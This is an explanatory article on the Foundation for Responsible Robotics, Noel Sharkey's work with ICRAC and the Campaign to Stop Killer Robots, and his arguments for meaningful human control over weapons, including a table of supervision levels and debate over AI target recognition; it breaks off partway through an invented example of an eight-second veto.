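# The Foundation for Responsible Robotics and the campaign against autonomous weapons

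## Who founded the Foundation, and how was it connected to the campaign against killer robots?

The Foundation for Responsible Robotics is a small non-profit that promotes the responsible design, use and regulation of robots. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, and Aimee van Wynsberghe, an ethicist then at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, launched it in London on 11 December 2015. It has worked mostly on civilian machines, such as care robots, sex robots and drones that carry medicine. But Sharkey had spent the eight years before the launch warning the public about weapons that choose and attack their own targets, so people who knew him from that work could easily take the Foundation for part of the movement against "killer robots".

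Sharkey held roles in two older groups in that movement. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a group of scholars that dates from 2009. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of organisations that went public in 2013. As far as the published rosters show, van Wynsberghe held no role in either group.

### Autonomous weapons and remotely piloted drones

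An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners call it a "killer robot". A remotely piloted drone is not one, even if it carries missiles and flies most of its route on autopilot, because a person still looks at the camera feed, picks the target and decides to fire. In the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Sharkey called target identification and the decision to kill the "critical functions", and emphasized the decision more. Whether a weapon is autonomous can depend on how it is used. Richard Moyes, who runs the British disarmament group Article 36, told the committee about sentry guns on the Korean border that can target people by themselves, though nobody was using them in that mode.

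Sharkey and Moyes defined autonomous weapons differently at the same hearing. For Moyes, an autonomous weapon is any system whose sensors determine exactly where and when force is applied after a commander activates it. This includes missile defences that have been in service for years, which Moyes did not want to ban. Sharkey called such defences weapons that "sense and react to military objects", and reserved "autonomous weapon" for machines to which people have delegated the decision to kill. His example was MANTIS, a German system that shoots down incoming mortar shells. He said that, according to the manufacturer's small print, it could also work out where a shell came from. If it then fired at that spot by itself, without checking for civilians nearby, Sharkey would count it as an autonomous weapon. So whether armies already own autonomous weapons depends partly on the definition. The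 two men agreed about the cases that worried them most.

### ICRAC and the Campaign

Sharkey founded ICRAC at Sheffield in September 2009 with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. *New Scientist* described the four as a robotics expert, a physicist, a bioethicist and a philosopher. Its founding *Mission Statement* (2009) called on governments to start discussing an arms control regime for military robots. It proposed banning armed autonomous systems, on the ground that machines should not decide to kill people. It also proposed limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems, and bans on nuclear-armed unmanned systems and on robot weapons in space.

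ICRAC's agenda was therefore wider than autonomous weapons from the start, but it treated these weapons more severely than piloted drones. In October 2010, a majority of participants at an expert workshop in Berlin endorsed a statement that called for a ban on armed autonomous robots. For remotely operated vehicles, it called only for restrictions, such as limits on range, payload, endurance and the number each state could field. Some participants disagreed with the text, and others could not sign because of their employers.

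ICRAC, an NGO whose members are individuals, most of them academics, was a founding member of the Campaign, which is a coalition of organisations. Human Rights Watch began coordinating the coalition in 2012 and that November published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case against fully autonomous weapons, with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The Campaign launched publicly on 23 April 2013. According to Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), it then had over twenty NGOs in ten countries and wanted a ban on the development, production and use of such weapons before anyone fielded them. IBTimes UK reported that the coalition had grown to 54 NGOs by the time the Foundation launched, and Stop Killer Robots now counts more than 250 NGOs and academic partners.

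Sharkey spoke for the Campaign and led one of the groups that governed it, but he did not run it. Press profiles and event notices often present him as a leader of the Campaign, which is true only in that limited sense. Robohub called him a spokesperson in 2013, beside a photograph of him at the launch with the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams. He also came to chair ICRAC, which sat on the steering committee, the Campaign's main decision-making body. In October 2018 ICRAC was one of the committee's eleven members, along with Amnesty International, Article 36 and the Dutch peace organisation PAX, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018). Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign day to day, and her organisation kept that role until 2021, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee*. In June 2023 Moyes told the Lords committee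 that he was now coordinating the coalition.

He probably had more influence than a single seat would give him. At states' first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons, in Geneva in May 2014, he addressed the main session and debated the technical problems with Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who thought robots might one day protect civilians better than soldiers do. Eighty-seven countries attended, and Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, saw the meeting as the discussion that ICRAC's founders had asked for five years earlier.

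### The Foundation

Nineteen months after that meeting, Sharkey and van Wynsberghe presented the Foundation to journalists at the Science Media Centre, a London press office for science. Parkin's (2015) announcement for the University of Sheffield, *Robot revolution raises urgent societal issues not yet addressed by policy*, focused on automation at work, in the streets and at home. More than 20 technology scholars had joined the two founders. Other accounts of the day give the number as 22 or 25, perhaps because people were still joining or some counts included the founders.

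The Foundation aimed to bring researchers, manufacturers and policymakers together, draft codes of conduct and advise on regulation. The Public Sphere Project's *Responsible Robotics* (2015), an outsider's directory entry from the week after the launch, lists the slogan "Accountable Innovation for the Humans Behind the Robots" and an address at the University of Sheffield. The Foundation was later based in The Hague. It was meant to help the robotics industry as well as criticise it, and by 2019 it was developing a quality mark for robots with the accounting firm Deloitte. ICRAC had been founded to get certain machines banned, so the two bodies needed rather different relationships with the people who build robots.

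The Foundation's structure explains some of the confusion about who ran it. It had a board of directors with three officers, an executive board of more than twenty scholars, and expert committees, including one for technical expertise and one for legal expertise. Coeckelbergh says in *policy advising* that he joined the Technical Expertise Committee in 2016.

### Sharkey's offices and their dates

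Sharkey traced his public warnings to a 2007 article in the *Guardian*, two years before ICRAC existed. It is less clear when he became ICRAC's chair. Aarhus University's *Noel Sharkey*, a biography for a 2016 conference, describes him as "chair elect", which normally means that someone has been elected but has not yet taken office, though it may be a loose way of writing "elected chair". He spoke at the UN as chair in April 2018 and still introduced himself as chairman to the Lords committee in June 2023. ICRAC now lists Asaro, a vice-chair in 2019, as chair and Sharkey as emeritus chair.

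Sharkey's titles at the Foundation varied between documents. At the launch he was chair of the executive board, and van Wynsberghe was president. In 2018 the board of directors had three officers: van Wynsberghe as president, Sharkey as treasurer, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, then at Santa Clara University in California, as secretary. Sharkey's titles need not conflict, because they belong to two different boards. "Co-director", the title outsiders used most, seems to have been a looser label for the people in charge. Barton (2018), in *New report highlights how drones can be used for good of society*, used it for both founders in June 2018.

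The science journalist Caroline Ring, however, wrote in her interview *Why Robotics Needs Responsibility* that van Wynsberghe was co-directing the Foundation "together with Shannon Vallor", and mentioned Sharkey only as the person with whom van Wynsberghe had started it. The interview dates from 2019, since it refers to the Foundation's start four years before and the page lists an October 2019 funding deadline as still to come. In April 2019 University College Dublin, where Sharkey gave a public lecture, still described him as co-director in *Are robots out to get us?* (2019). He could have left the post in the following months, but nobody seems to have announced it. The simpler explanation is that Vallor was also a director, as the Computer History Museum's *Shannon Vallor* confirms, and that Ring named her but not Sharkey.

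There is less evidence after 2019. Van Wynsberghe was still co-director in 2021, by which time she had moved to a professorship in Bonn, according to INFORMATIK 2021's *Prof Dr. Aimee van Wynsberghe*. An undated biography, the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Noel Sharkey*, lists him as both co-director and chair of ICRAC. It credits him with more than four decades in the field, while the 2016 biography says more than three, so it is probably the later of the two, but it may not date from after 2019. When Sharkey introduced himself to the Lords in 2023, he mentioned ICRAC and the Campaign but not the Foundation. This is only weak evidence that he had left the Foundation, because the inquiry was about weapons. He did hold office in both organisations at once from at least 2018 until the spring of 2019, and very likely from 2016.

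### Formal ties and personal ones

The most likely formal link between the Foundation and the Campaign would be membership, but it is unclear whether the Foundation was ever a member. It had no seat of its own on the Campaign's steering committee in October 2018, and it is not on the later committee list that Stop Killer Robots published. Most of the Campaign's organisations never sat on that committee, so the Foundation could still have been an ordinary member.

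ICRAC came closer to claiming a connection. In *ICRAC and the responsible robotics revolution*, published on ICRAC's website in January 2016, Frank Sauer, an ICRAC officer, wrote that the group was committed to regulating robotic weapons and to keeping robotics peaceful, and that Sharkey had co-founded the Foundation "to further pursue this latter goal" (Sauer, 2016). This is good evidence that people in ICRAC saw the Foundation as a civilian companion to their own work. It does not show that ICRAC created the Foundation, paid for it or had any say in it. Sauer credited Sharkey personally, and the passage he quoted from the founders' own article was about workplaces, streets and homes, and did not mention weapons.

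The remaining ties run through individuals. Apart from Sharkey himself, at least two people worked in both organisations:

- Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield who had written with Noel Sharkey on robot care for the elderly, spoke at the Foundation's launch and sat on its executive board, as Aarhus University's *Amanda Sharkey* records. At ICRAC she was membership secretary, and the group's later roster has her as a vice-chair.
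- Kristen Thomasen, a Canadian law professor who specialises in drones and privacy, served on the Foundation's Legal Expertise Committee and on ICRAC, according to ICRAC's *Kristen Thomasen*. She also commented publicly on the Foundation's 2018 report about civilian drones.

ICRAC's member page does not list van Wynsberghe or Vallor. Nor does it list Johanna Seibt, a philosopher based in Denmark who spoke at the launch, or Denise Soesilo, who helped present the drone report for the Technical Expertise Committee. The overlap may be larger than three people, given the size of the executive board, but of the three officers who made up the Foundation's board of directors in 2018, only Sharkey belonged to ICRAC.

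## What did the Foundation itself say about autonomous weapons?

The Foundation said very little about autonomous weapons, and nothing that amounts to a position. No statement, submission to governments or signature on the subject in its own name has come to light, though one may still exist, because small organisations leave patchy public records. In the Foundation's known announcements from 2015 to 2018, weapons come up only in passing or when Sharkey mentions his own campaigning. He said a great deal about weapons in those years, so it matters in each case whether he was speaking for the Foundation.

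### The launch in December 2015

Parkin's press release for the launch mentions weapons once, in a list of the work that service robots were taking on. "Policing and killing in armed conflict" comes between farming and monitoring climate change. Nobody quoted in the release discussed weapons. Sharkey wanted accountable robotics "without stifling innovation". Amanda Sharkey complained that the British government's robotics strategy dealt with the economy and ignored the dangers to citizens' rights. The most concrete warning was about jobs. The Bank of England's chief economist had said that new technologies could replace as many as 15 million of them. The Science Media Centre, the press office that hosted the event, named two hazards in its notice, *media launch of Foundation for Responsible Robotics*. These were human rights violations and mass unemployment. The notice does not mention robots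 that kill people, though they could come under human rights.

The *Independent* gave a different impression the next day. Nimmo (2015), in *How fearful should we be about the rise of the robots?*, asked which "unforeseen problems" Sharkey had in mind, and answered that warfare was the main one. Nimmo may have heard this from Sharkey directly, but the article doesn't quote him on weapons, and all its quotations from him also appear in the press release. The passage on warfare is immediately followed by a mention of his position as chairman of ICRAC. It is decent evidence that warfare worried Sharkey, but weak evidence that the Foundation planned to work on it.

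Other journalists treated the Foundation and the campaign separately. The reporter for IBTimes UK wrote about robots that monitor old people, robots that look after children, and police drones, which North Dakota had allowed its officers to arm with tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets. A separate part of the article credited Sharkey and a group of fellow scientists with the effort to ban killer robots, without mentioning the Foundation. Sean Welsh, a doctoral candidate in robot ethics, made a similar separation in the World Economic Forum's *Should we be concerned about the safety of AI and robotics?*. He mentioned the Campaign to explain who Sharkey was, and none of the aims he listed for the Foundation concerned weapons.

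The founders stated a general principle that bears on weapons. In van Wynsberghe's words, "Robots are only as responsible as the humans who build and use them." According to IBTimes UK, both founders thought that robots were far too stupid to trust with important problems and that humans must not cede control. Anyone who believes this about care robots has good reason to believe it about weapons. But the principle alone doesn't justify the ban the Campaign wanted. A government could agree that commanders must answer for their robots and still buy robots that pick their own targets.

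The Foundation's remit was wide enough to include weapons. In the *Research Fortnight* article that Sauer quoted in January 2016, the founders promised to advocate for new regulations and laws, and the quoted passage did not limit this work to civilian machines. Sauer tied the Foundation only to ICRAC's peaceful aim, but this limit reflected ICRAC's understanding of the Foundation rather than the Foundation's own account.

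### The drones report of 2018

The Foundation came closest to the subject in June 2018, when it published *Drones in the Service of Society* in The Hague. It chose the robot that the public most associated with killing and wrote about what else the machine could do. Barton listed five uses:

- humanitarian aid, such as collecting data in a crisis or delivering food and medicine
- environmental protection, including the observation of endangered species
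- emergency services, from searching for missing people to inspecting damaged infrastructure
- journalism in places that reporters cannot otherwise reach
- activism, for example gathering evidence of industrial pollution or cruelty to livestock

The five findings are about how to do these things responsibly. The first was that operators need to reduce the stress and trauma that drones can cause, and that this needs more research. The authors also wanted stricter privacy and data protection for operators and the people whose data they collect. Anyone planning a drone operation should consider human dignity and justice beforehand, starting with the choice and design of the drone. Private groups, including charities, should have to coordinate with professional rescuers before flying into a disaster zone, because they could get in the way. People planning humanitarian or journalistic flights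 should consult the existing guidelines and codes of practice. The finding about trauma is the most closely related to war, because people who have lived under armed drones might well fear one that brings medicine, but that connection is an inference and is not in Barton's summary.

The Science Media Centre's *foundation for responsible robotics report on drones in the service of society*, written for journalists, contrasted drones that target militants with drones that find and save casualties. Sharkey similarly said in his comment for the press release that he had long campaigned against "the excessive use of drones in armed conflict and policing", but that "we mustn't throw the baby out with the bathwater".

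This is the strongest remark about weapons in the Foundation's known publicity, but it is not a position on autonomous weapons. Sharkey spoke in the first person singular about work he had done elsewhere. He objected to excessive use, a much milder complaint than the one he made at the UN. People were flying most of the armed drones he was complaining about, so the remark doesn't show what the Foundation thought about a machine that decides for itself.

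Even a stronger passage in the drones report might not have represented the Foundation's view. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics' *Our Sexual Future with robots* (2017) explains in a footnote that the Foundation's consultation papers air the opinions of all stakeholders and "do not necessarily express the opinions of the Foundation and its members". The drones report was also a consultation report, so the same disclaimer presumably applies to it.

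### The quality mark

Whoever awards a certificate has to decide what deserves approval. In October 2018 the Foundation and Deloitte announced a quality mark for robots and AI products, according to Consultancy.eu's *Deloitte launches certified quality mark for AI and Robotics* (2018). Deloitte's Dutch branch started the partnership, aiming to cover all of Europe and perhaps later the world. The technology news site Verdict reported that products would get a rating out of three, shown on a small sticker, and that Sharkey hoped to have the scheme running within a year.

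The criteria varied somewhat between descriptions. Verdict listed environmental protection, sustainability, the treatment of workers, safety and security. The announcement on the website of the Dutch robotics network RoboValley added integrity, ethical design, societal impact and human rights. *FRR Quality Mark for (AI Based) Robotics*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists seven values: security, safety, privacy, fairness, sustainability, accountability and transparency. An independent group of experts was to carry out the assessments.

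None of these descriptions makes clear whether a military product could have applied. The question probably hardly arose, given the scheme's likely customers. The announcement was written with "a concerned parent, an NGO worker, a farmer" or someone looking for a job in mind. In a petition, *Don't let AI and robot companies take away your rights*, the Foundation spoke for "we, the consumers" and compared the mark to nutrition labels and Fairtrade coffee. When Sharkey told Verdict that assessors would ask about a product's effect on "autonomy", he meant the autonomy of its users. If an arms manufacturer had applied, the published criteria would have been hard to apply, because a weapon can be secure and sustainably made and still select its own human targets. The assessors could have rejected it under human rights or accountability, but they would have had to work out for themselves what those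 words require of a weapon.

They may never have had to assess anything beyond a few trials. When TechRadar published *Certification for AI technology could soon be a reality*, no manufacturer had officially signed up, though some were lined up for pilot studies. The petition collected 214 supporters. The OECD's entry describes the project as in its pilot phase and gives no examples of anyone using the mark.

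### A ban the Foundation did support

The Foundation supported a ban on child-like sex robots, so it was not opposed to bans in principle.

The 2017 report on sex robots cautiously tried to set out the arguments for and against them, including the claim that such machines might keep some offenders away from real children, which most of the experts it cited rejected. It said that child-like robots needed attention and "perhaps" new international prohibitions. A footnote was a little less neutral, saying that the authors did not intend to promote making such products widely available. For sex robots in general, the report favored a broad public debate before governments regulated anything.

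The Foundation's firm position was on the CREEPER Act, an American bill to ban the import and transport of child sex dolls. Sharkey, speaking as the Foundation's co-director, told The Daily Beast's *Child Sex Robots Are Coming to America* that he supported the bill and had helped its sponsor's team to draft it. He also wanted international laws against the robots. The House of Representatives passed the bill unanimously on 13 June 2018, and *House Passes Donovan's "CREEPER Act" to Ban Child Sex Dolls* (2018), from the Office of Congressman Dan Donovan, named the Foundation among the bill's supporters. Van Wynsberghe later confirmed the position to Ring, saying that "we did take a stand" and that experimenting with such robots was unethical. She also said that the Foundation had given a talk at the Council of Europe and had worked with the "senator" behind the bill, although Donovan sat in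 the House. The bill went to the Senate but evidently did not become law, since BillTrack50's *CREEPER Act 2.0* (2025) records a successor with the same purpose, introduced in February 2025.

When the Foundation took an institutional position, it supported a specific bill, its name appeared on a public list of supporters, and a founder said "we". The House vote came six days after the drones report, in which Sharkey used only "I" when he spoke about weapons.

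The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, also offered an easy way to take a position on weapons that year. It organised a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 220 organisations and 2,800 individuals had signed by the time the institute recorded *Six experts explain the killer robots debate*. It is unclear whether the Foundation signed.

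### Why the focus was civilian

Neither founder seems to have explained in public why the Foundation concentrated on civilian robots, so any explanation is an inference.

The most likely reason the Foundation did not campaign on weapons is a division of labour. Sharkey already had ICRAC and the Campaign for his work on weapons, and both had experience of lobbying at the UN. A third organisation with the same spokesman would have added little. Sauer's note fits this well. However, the Foundation did address sex robots, even though a specialised group, the Campaign Against Sex Robots, already existed and appears right beside the Foundation on Donovan's list. Sharkey and van Wynsberghe did not run that group, so without the Foundation they would have had no organisation of their own to speak through on sex robots, whereas Sharkey had two on weapons. A division of labour therefore explains why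 the Foundation did not campaign on weapons, but it explains less well why the Foundation did not endorse, even in a sentence, what one of its founders was saying in Geneva.

Perhaps the Foundation did not want to upset the companies it hoped to work with, though by 2017 many companies were themselves speaking out about autonomous weapons. The Public Sphere Project recorded its aim of being "proactive and assistive to the robotics industry", and its quality mark depended on companies volunteering. A firm with military customers might have stayed away from an organisation that opposed some of what those customers bought. But AI and robotics companies warned in the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), addressed to the treaty body where states discuss autonomous weapons, that others might repurpose their technology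 for such weapons. The robot maker Clearpath Robotics and the trade group Silicon Valley Robotics signed the 2018 pledge. The Foundation could have joined them without isolating itself from the industry, so this explanation works only if it was worried about particular firms, and there is no evidence that it was.

The founders' expertise only partly explains the Foundation's choice of subjects. Van Wynsberghe came to robot ethics through a summer job at a Canadian centre for surgical robotics, and told Ring about later work on care robots, humanitarian drones, sex robots, agriculture and logistics. The Foundation published reports on two of those subjects. Sharkey, however, had studied the ethics of military robots since 2006, and the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung describes much of his later work as lobbying for a ban on autonomous weapons. Van Wynsberghe's interests may well have set the agenda,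 but the Foundation had the knowledge to comment on weapons, because Sharkey, one of the best-known experts on the subject, was on its board.

### Civilian robots with weapons attached

Critics could object that a foundation for civilian robots cannot leave the issue of weapons to others, because people can arm civilian robots. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives. Police in Maine have twice used an explosive-carrying robot to destroy property during a standoff. Fortune (2023) reported that few police robots come with weapons but officers can easily attach rifles or bombs, and that no federal agency tracks such uses.

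Robot makers took up this problem in 2022, when a group of companies promised in Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities* not to weaponise their advanced general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to support others who do. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to look into technical features that make the robots harder to arm. The pledge covers remote-controlled robots as well as autonomous ones. It has a large exemption, since the signatories took no issue with existing technologies that states use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. PAL Robotics, a maker of humanoid robots, backed the pledge and went further, opposing any military use of robots. The pledge does not bind other companies. Ghost Robotics had already built a robot dog with a rifle and marketed it to the military, as the ACLU of Florida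 pointed out.

The best reply on the Foundation's behalf is that arming a robot and letting it choose its targets are separate steps. In Dallas, police officers chose the target and decided to kill him, so the robot was a weapon but not an autonomous one. Manufacturers can make the first step harder by refusing a sale, revoking a licence or designing a robot that is hard to convert. Persuading them to do this is ordinary work for a group that promotes responsible robotics, and it doesn't require a position on what armies should be allowed to build.

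This reply has merit, but it gets weaker as civilian robots improve. If a robot can already find its way through a building and recognise people, whoever arms it has much less to do before it can attack on its own. The reply also depends on the Foundation having used its influence. A promise not to arm the product would have been a natural condition for the quality mark, but none of the published descriptions includes one.

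## What is Sharkey's argument for meaningful human control, and does it hold?

Sharkey argued his case against autonomous weapons in academic articles and in papers for ICRAC, not through the Foundation. He claimed that machines cannot do what the law of war requires of an attacker, and that even if they could, they should not decide to kill people. He also tried to define how much a person must do for the decision to be theirs, since someone who presses a button whenever a computer suggests it is barely deciding anything. This requirement is usually called "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* credits Moyes's group Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of the debate.

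### Three problems with armed robots

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, published in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Sharkey (2012) called for a worldwide ban on developing machines that target people by themselves. His three reasons concerned distinction, proportionality and accountability.

Distinction is the duty to tell combatants from civilians, and from fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Sharkey thought a robot's sensors could show that something was human, but not much more. He also thought nobody could write the definition of a civilian into a program, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. Robots, in his view, also had no common sense about what was happening around them. He gave the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar and dives onto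 it unless its database lists the radar as friendly, and so cannot tell an anti-aircraft station from a school with a radar on the roof.

Proportionality forbids attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sharkey split this into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aim that kill the fewest bystanders, and the US military already had software for it, called "bugsplat". He wrote that near a school with 200 children, such software might reduce the number killed from 200 to fifty. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all, and he thought only a responsible human commander could make that judgment.

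His third reason was that a robot cannot be held accountable for what it does. If it made a mistake, the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who chose to deploy it might be to blame, and any of them could say that somebody had tampered with it.

Sharkey believed that people overlooked these limits partly because researchers described their programs in human terms. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had called such labels "wishful mnemonics", since a routine named UNDERSTAND expresses what its programmer hopes for and not what it does. Sharkey's main target was Arkin's design for a robot with "guilt". In that design, guilt is a single number, V_guilt, which rises whenever the system registers an ethical violation, and it relies on people to tell it about them. The rule is roughly:

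IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

Once the number passes a fixed limit, the set of permitted lethal actions becomes empty and the robot stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat and said that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name. His objection to the name is fair, but it doesn't show that the mechanism would fail, since a device that works like a thermostat can still be effective.

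### Arkin's objection and present-day AI

Arkin's case requires a robot only to break the law less often than people do, not to have a conscience. He was worried by a US Army report on the battlefield ethics of soldiers and marines in Iraq, and he thought robots could do better. People have sometimes done worse than their equipment. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

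Sharkey replied in 2012 that Arkin was describing software that depended on other systems nobody had built. The software had no sensors and no way to tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. That was a good reply at the time, but much of it is now out of date.

Machine vision is now far better. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, image-recognition software from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press, and two of them died. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software found the vehicle but nobody worked out who was in it.

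The missing definition of a civilian matters less too, because programs now learn from examples, so Sharkey adjusted his argument. He told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that battlefields keep producing situations unlike any in the training data. He described US marines in Afghanistan who were about to shoot some insurgents in an alley, noticed that they were carrying a coffin, and bowed their heads instead. He said an autonomous weapon would probably have killed them all, and that if engineers trained it to spare people with coffins, every insurgent would carry one. The first claim looks weaker now, since a good general-purpose model could very likely recognise a funeral. The second is true, but insurgents could also use coffins to deceive marines.

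Sharkey's boldest technical claim was that human-level discrimination with adequate common sense "may be computationally intractable". *WARBENCH* (2026) is a benchmark that tests language models on 136 military scenarios. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 92.0% for compliance with the law of war, and newer models would probably do better. That score makes it hard to argue that legal judgement in war is beyond computers in principle. However, Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a portable device, scored 31.0%, and a drone that has lost its radio link can use only the computer it carries. The benchmark scenarios also supply facts that a weapon would have to collect with its own sensors. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, making up 38% of the total across all models, and judging proportionality is close to what Sharkey called the hard problem.

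So Sharkey's claim that machines cannot obey the law has narrowed to a claim that the machines aboard weapons are not yet reliable enough. That may justify a ban today, but engineers could make them reliable enough to remove that justification. Arkin's supporters also still need evidence that AI makes war more humane, and one early case is discouraging. Shabibi studied the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no sign that it reduced harm to civilians, which instead increased. The study doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, and Maven is software that helps people choose targets, not an autonomous weapon.

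### The decision to kill

Sharkey's moral objection to automating the decision to kill does not depend on how well the machines work. In a lecture, he asked, "Who in his right mind would automate the decision to kill?" (Northeastern University, *The humanitarian case against killer robots*, 2013). ICRAC told states in April 2018 that the computing technique behind a weapon's autonomy did not matter.

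Sharkey defended this premise only briefly in 2012, writing that people devised the laws of war and that only people understand the reasons for them. Moyes gave the Lords a fuller defence. He said it was dehumanising to reduce people to data points and process them for death without anyone engaging with the decision to use force against each particular person.

The philosopher Wood disagrees, arguing that militaries can permissibly use weapons that select and attack targets with no human oversight at the time. That view has an obvious appeal. Suppose a machine killed half as many civilians as soldiers would in the same battle. Refusing to use it would mean accepting extra civilian deaths so that a human made the decision. Some people will accept those deaths, as they accept the harm that other absolute prohibitions can cause, but in his writings on weapons Sharkey mostly avoids the choice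 by denying that such a machine is coming.

The moral premise is also narrower than it sounds, and is most persuasive for machines that select people as targets. Sharkey has no objection to a gun that shoots down mortar shells by itself. Robert Sparrow, who founded ICRAC with him, said in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that a modern anti-tank mine can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and that it is hard to get too worried about it.

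The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Sharkey quotes, argued that trials after the event are only one way to enforce the laws of war, and that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would spare civilians. Sharkey answered that more civilians could be in danger if nobody was accountable. Neither side had data to support its claim. A government could make the commander who activates the weapon liable for everything it does, but Sharkey thought this unfair if the fault lay with the programmer. Holding the commander liable seems fair only if the commander could reasonably foresee what the weapon would do, so accountability depends on control.

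### Is existing law enough?

Many lawyers think existing law already covers these concerns. It binds whoever uses a weapon, and Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful. *Reentering the Loop*, a discussion from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law centre, assumes that states will have confirmed an autonomous weapon's compliance before they use it.

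Sharkey doubted that they could. He told the Lords that only about twelve countries can carry out such reviews, and that the drafters of 1977 assumed humans would control weapons. Testers can measure a missile's energy, but they have no formal method for predicting how an autonomous system will behave against an enemy's systems. Moyes added that governments often keep their reviews secret, so they never develop shared standards. A government's internal rules can fail as well. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that officials did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines.

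This answer is also a problem for "meaningful human certification", which a former US Navy fighter pilot turned robotics professor raised as a possible alternative to control in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Certification needs the tests that Sharkey says nobody has. But Sharkey's point supports better tests and clearer rules about as well as it supports a ban. Moyes thought that most of the new rules he wanted could be read as spelling out existing law. Only a ban on machines that target people would clearly go further.

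### The scale of supervision

Sharkey's *Staying in the loop* (2016), a chapter for a book on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons, adapts research on how people supervise machinery. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) gives diplomats a short version with five levels.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
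| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

The verdicts rely on a distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized. People use the first to ride bicycles and the second to make diplomatic decisions, and stress or hurry easily disrupts the second. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt and invent explanations. In Sharkey's examples, a hurried observer mistakes farm workers loading muckrakes onto a truck for men loading rifles, and a man with a gun seems hostile until somebody looks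 around and sees the wolf that is after his goats. People reasoning automatically also tend to accept whatever a computer suggests, an over-trust that psychologists call automation bias.

Sharkey cited an experiment by the engineer M.L. Cummings on software for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators who had to approve the computer's choices were significantly less accurate when its recommendations were wrong. To show the dangers of giving operators little time to veto an attack, he cited the American Patriot batteries that shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. He dated the incidents to 2004, but they happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

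The line between Levels 2 and 3 looks too sharp. Sharkey himself warned that people tend to take the top target on a ranked list. An officer who has an hour and fresh images to decide whether to approve one target would probably deliberate better than one who hurries through a list. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) makes a similar point about the Pentagon's use of AI, arguing that what counts is how much control people retain, not where they sit in relation to a decision.

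The statement that Sharkey delivered to the UN on 11 April 2018, ICRAC (2018), avoids this problem by describing what the person must be able to do. "Ideally", it says, three conditions should hold in every attack:

- The commander or operator has full awareness of the target area and its context, and can notice and react to anything that has changed since the planning.
- They take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack might do.
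- They can quickly suspend or abort the attack.

ICRAC also wanted designers to make weapons incapable of operating without such control. The Red Cross lists similar requirements for supervising autonomous systems: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so (ICRC, 2019).

The conditions partly answer the common criticism that "meaningful" is too vague to regulate. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) went further in a paper for ICRAC, turning the word into if-then rules that build on Sharkey's levels. Moyes wanted users to understand what will trigger a weapon, and to limit how long and over how large an area it operates. The law of war also already relies on similarly vague words, such as "excessive".

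A bigger difficulty is that ICRAC's wording is too strict. A crew that fires a cruise missile at a distant building rarely has "full" awareness of the people around it at that moment. Taken literally, the conditions would rule out many ordinary long-range weapons. A treaty would need a lower threshold, and its drafters would have to argue about how much awareness is enough.

### An invented example: eight seconds to veto

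Suppose that an army's drones watch a farming district for rocket launchers. When the software finds a match, an officer sees a cropped picture, a label reading "launcher, 94%" and an eight-second countdown. A missile launches unless the officer presses stop. One afternoon the picture shows two men lifting long tubes, which are actually irrigation pipes, onto a lorry.

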